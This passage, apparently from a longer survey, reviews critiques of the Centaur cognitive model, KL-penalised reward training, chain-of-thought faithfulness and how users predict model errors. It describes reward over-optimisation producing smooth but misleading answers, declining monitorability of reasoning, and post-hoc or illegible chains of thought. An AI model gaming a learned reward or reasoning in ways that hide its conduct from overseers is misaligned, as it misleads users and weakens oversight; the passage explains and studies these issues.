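In all these tests Centaur received the participant's real earlier choices before predicting the next one, so its mistakes could not accumulate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) let it make the choices itself and found large departures from human behaviour. One test used the horizon task, in which people choose between two options and have either one free choice or six. People with six choices explore first and settle on the better option later. Centaur showed no comparable shift, and having more choices did not affect it as it affects people. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in the same task, Centaur explored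 about as much as people did and earned a similar average reward, 54.1 points against 52.8. Different patterns of choices over time can produce similar average rewards, but that does not fully explain why the two teams disagree about exploration.

Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differ considerably from people's, according to findings by Jeffery Bowers and colleagues reported in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. According to course slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur can repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and when it fails, it loses the whole list. People lose a few items at a time, from much shorter lists. Centaur had done well on the memory tasks in its original evaluation, where the lists were short enough for people to manage.

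*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models people's behaviour but not their cognition, because it includes no mechanism that could produce their choices. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to a reader completing a story about someone in an experiment, rather than to a participant. Both criticisms also apply to Maia. They matter little to a researcher who only needs predictions under familiar conditions, but if a model lacks the right mechanism, there is no assurance that its predictions will hold under unfamiliar ones.

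Centaur is useful for tasks similar to those in its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used its simulated choices to look for theories of how people weigh several pieces of evidence, and found theories that also held for real people. The paper gives three likely reasons why this worked, which are that the task closely resembled one in the training data, participants never learned whether they were right, and each choice was independent of the last. In the horizon task, chess and driving, choices are not independent in this way.

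### The anchored formula with a learned reward

Developers often train language models on rewards with a KL penalty for departing from the starting model, which imitates human text. The formula for the best policy is then the same as for the anchored chess and Diplomacy programs, with the starting model as the anchor, a whole text in place of a move, and β in place of λ as the weight of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the initial probabilities, the reward acts as evidence, and training moves the model towards the updated probabilities. On this reading, reward training mostly selects among texts the model could already have written.

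The anchor is weaker for language models than in games. In chess, the penalty applies to one move at a time, but a text has hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and their divergences add up. Even an average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for the model to always write a kind of answer that it used to write once in 22,000 attempts.

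The second difference is in the reward. A chess program can check its values against finished games, while a language model's reward often comes from a network that learned from people's comparisons. Suppose the starting model writes a smooth but misleading kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward network scores it 1 point too high. The best policy then writes such answers 0.7 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, 13 per cent with β = 0.2 and 96 per cent with β = 0.1. As β falls, the learned reward rises while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

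Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties increased the learned reward for the same divergence but did not increase the true reward. In practice, the penalty often had little more effect than stopping training once the model had diverged by a certain amount.

The anchor looked much more useful in driving than in language models, probably in part because training started from different points. A language model starts at its anchor, so stopping early also keeps it close to human text. The driving programs started from random behaviour, so stopping early only produces a bad driver. The rewards also had different faults. The driving reward omitted conventions, which recordings of people can supply. A reward network that scores misleading answers highly rewards the language model for moving away from its anchor,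 and the penalty only sets how much extra reward is needed to make the move worthwhile.

### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An overseer who reads it may notice a mistake or a bad intention before the model acts, which no chess engine's search allows. But reward training usually scores only the final answer, so it does not favour steps that a person can follow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* treats each piece of reasoning as an action whose reward arrives at the end.

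Solutions became harder to follow in OpenAI's experiments until prover-verifier training stopped this. More accurate models also tended to produce reasoning that was harder to continue. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports decreased monitorability, so overseers can learn less about the model's conduct by watching it.

Text that reads like human thought may still misreport how the model reached its answer. The textbook warns that a chain of thought is "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning". A model might recall the answer to a problem from its training data and then write a tidy derivation that played no part in producing that answer. Another might reason in clipped fragments and foreign words that determine the result but that nobody can read.

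Changing a step and letting the model continue can help tell these cases apart. If someone changes 17 × 24 = 408 to 17 × 24 = 418 in the derivation, a model that relies on the text should either correct the error or reach a different answer. If it does neither, that step probably didn't affect the answer. Readers can't run this test by reading alone, so their ratings of clarity are weak evidence of faithfulness.

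A KL penalty towards human text helps only with readability. It could even make the problem harder to see, because it would still push a model to write familiar-looking steps after the model's computation had changed.

### Where people expect a model to succeed

Most users never read a model's reasoning and decide from experience what to trust it with. If it has answered a hard physics question correctly, they may assume it can also do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks from two standard test collections. Each example recorded how seeing a model get one thing right or wrong changed a person's view of where else it would succeed. These inferences were regular enough for a language-processing program to predict.

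The researchers then compared people's expectations with the models' results. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the weaker model makes mistakes where people expect them, so users give it only easy questions and it answers 95 per cent of them correctly. The stronger model is more accurate overall, but its mistakes are scattered, and it correctly answers 90 per cent of the questions users give it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 10, the weaker model averages 0.45 points per question (0.95 − 0.5) and the stronger one averages −0.1 (0.9 − 1). If a mistake lost only 1 point, both would be worth using.

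GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. That reduces the harm, but the remaining mistakes are no easier to foresee, and people entrust better models with more important work. KataGo's defeats by a weak adversary showed that a strong Go program can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee.

### What carries over from games

Self-play settles on arbitrary conventions when success depends on others, and this is the finding that transfers best. It appeared in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy, and again in driving at junctions in Tartu. Human data also helps in driving, where a small amount made drivers trained by self-play more compatible with recorded human drivers. Whether human data or carefully designed variety works better is as unsettled for driving as it was for Overcooked.

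Both in games and outside them, a model that predicts single decisions accurately may still not behave like a human over a whole run. The cloned Minecraft builder fell behind real people, the driving imitators crashed, and Centaur stopped following the human pattern when it had to continue from its own choices.

Language models and driving lack the dependable score that chess provides. When the reward is learned, a developer who loosens the anchor can't tell from the reward alone whether the model is getting better at the task or only at earning reward. Mathematics problems with known answers are an exception, which may be why so much research on readable reasoning uses them.

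Testing with people has not carried over well from games to driving either. Thousands of people played against Allie, but none of the driving results above involved a person who could react. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest testing the programs on a simulated road shared with people in virtual reality, much as the Overcooked trials tested cooperation with human partners.
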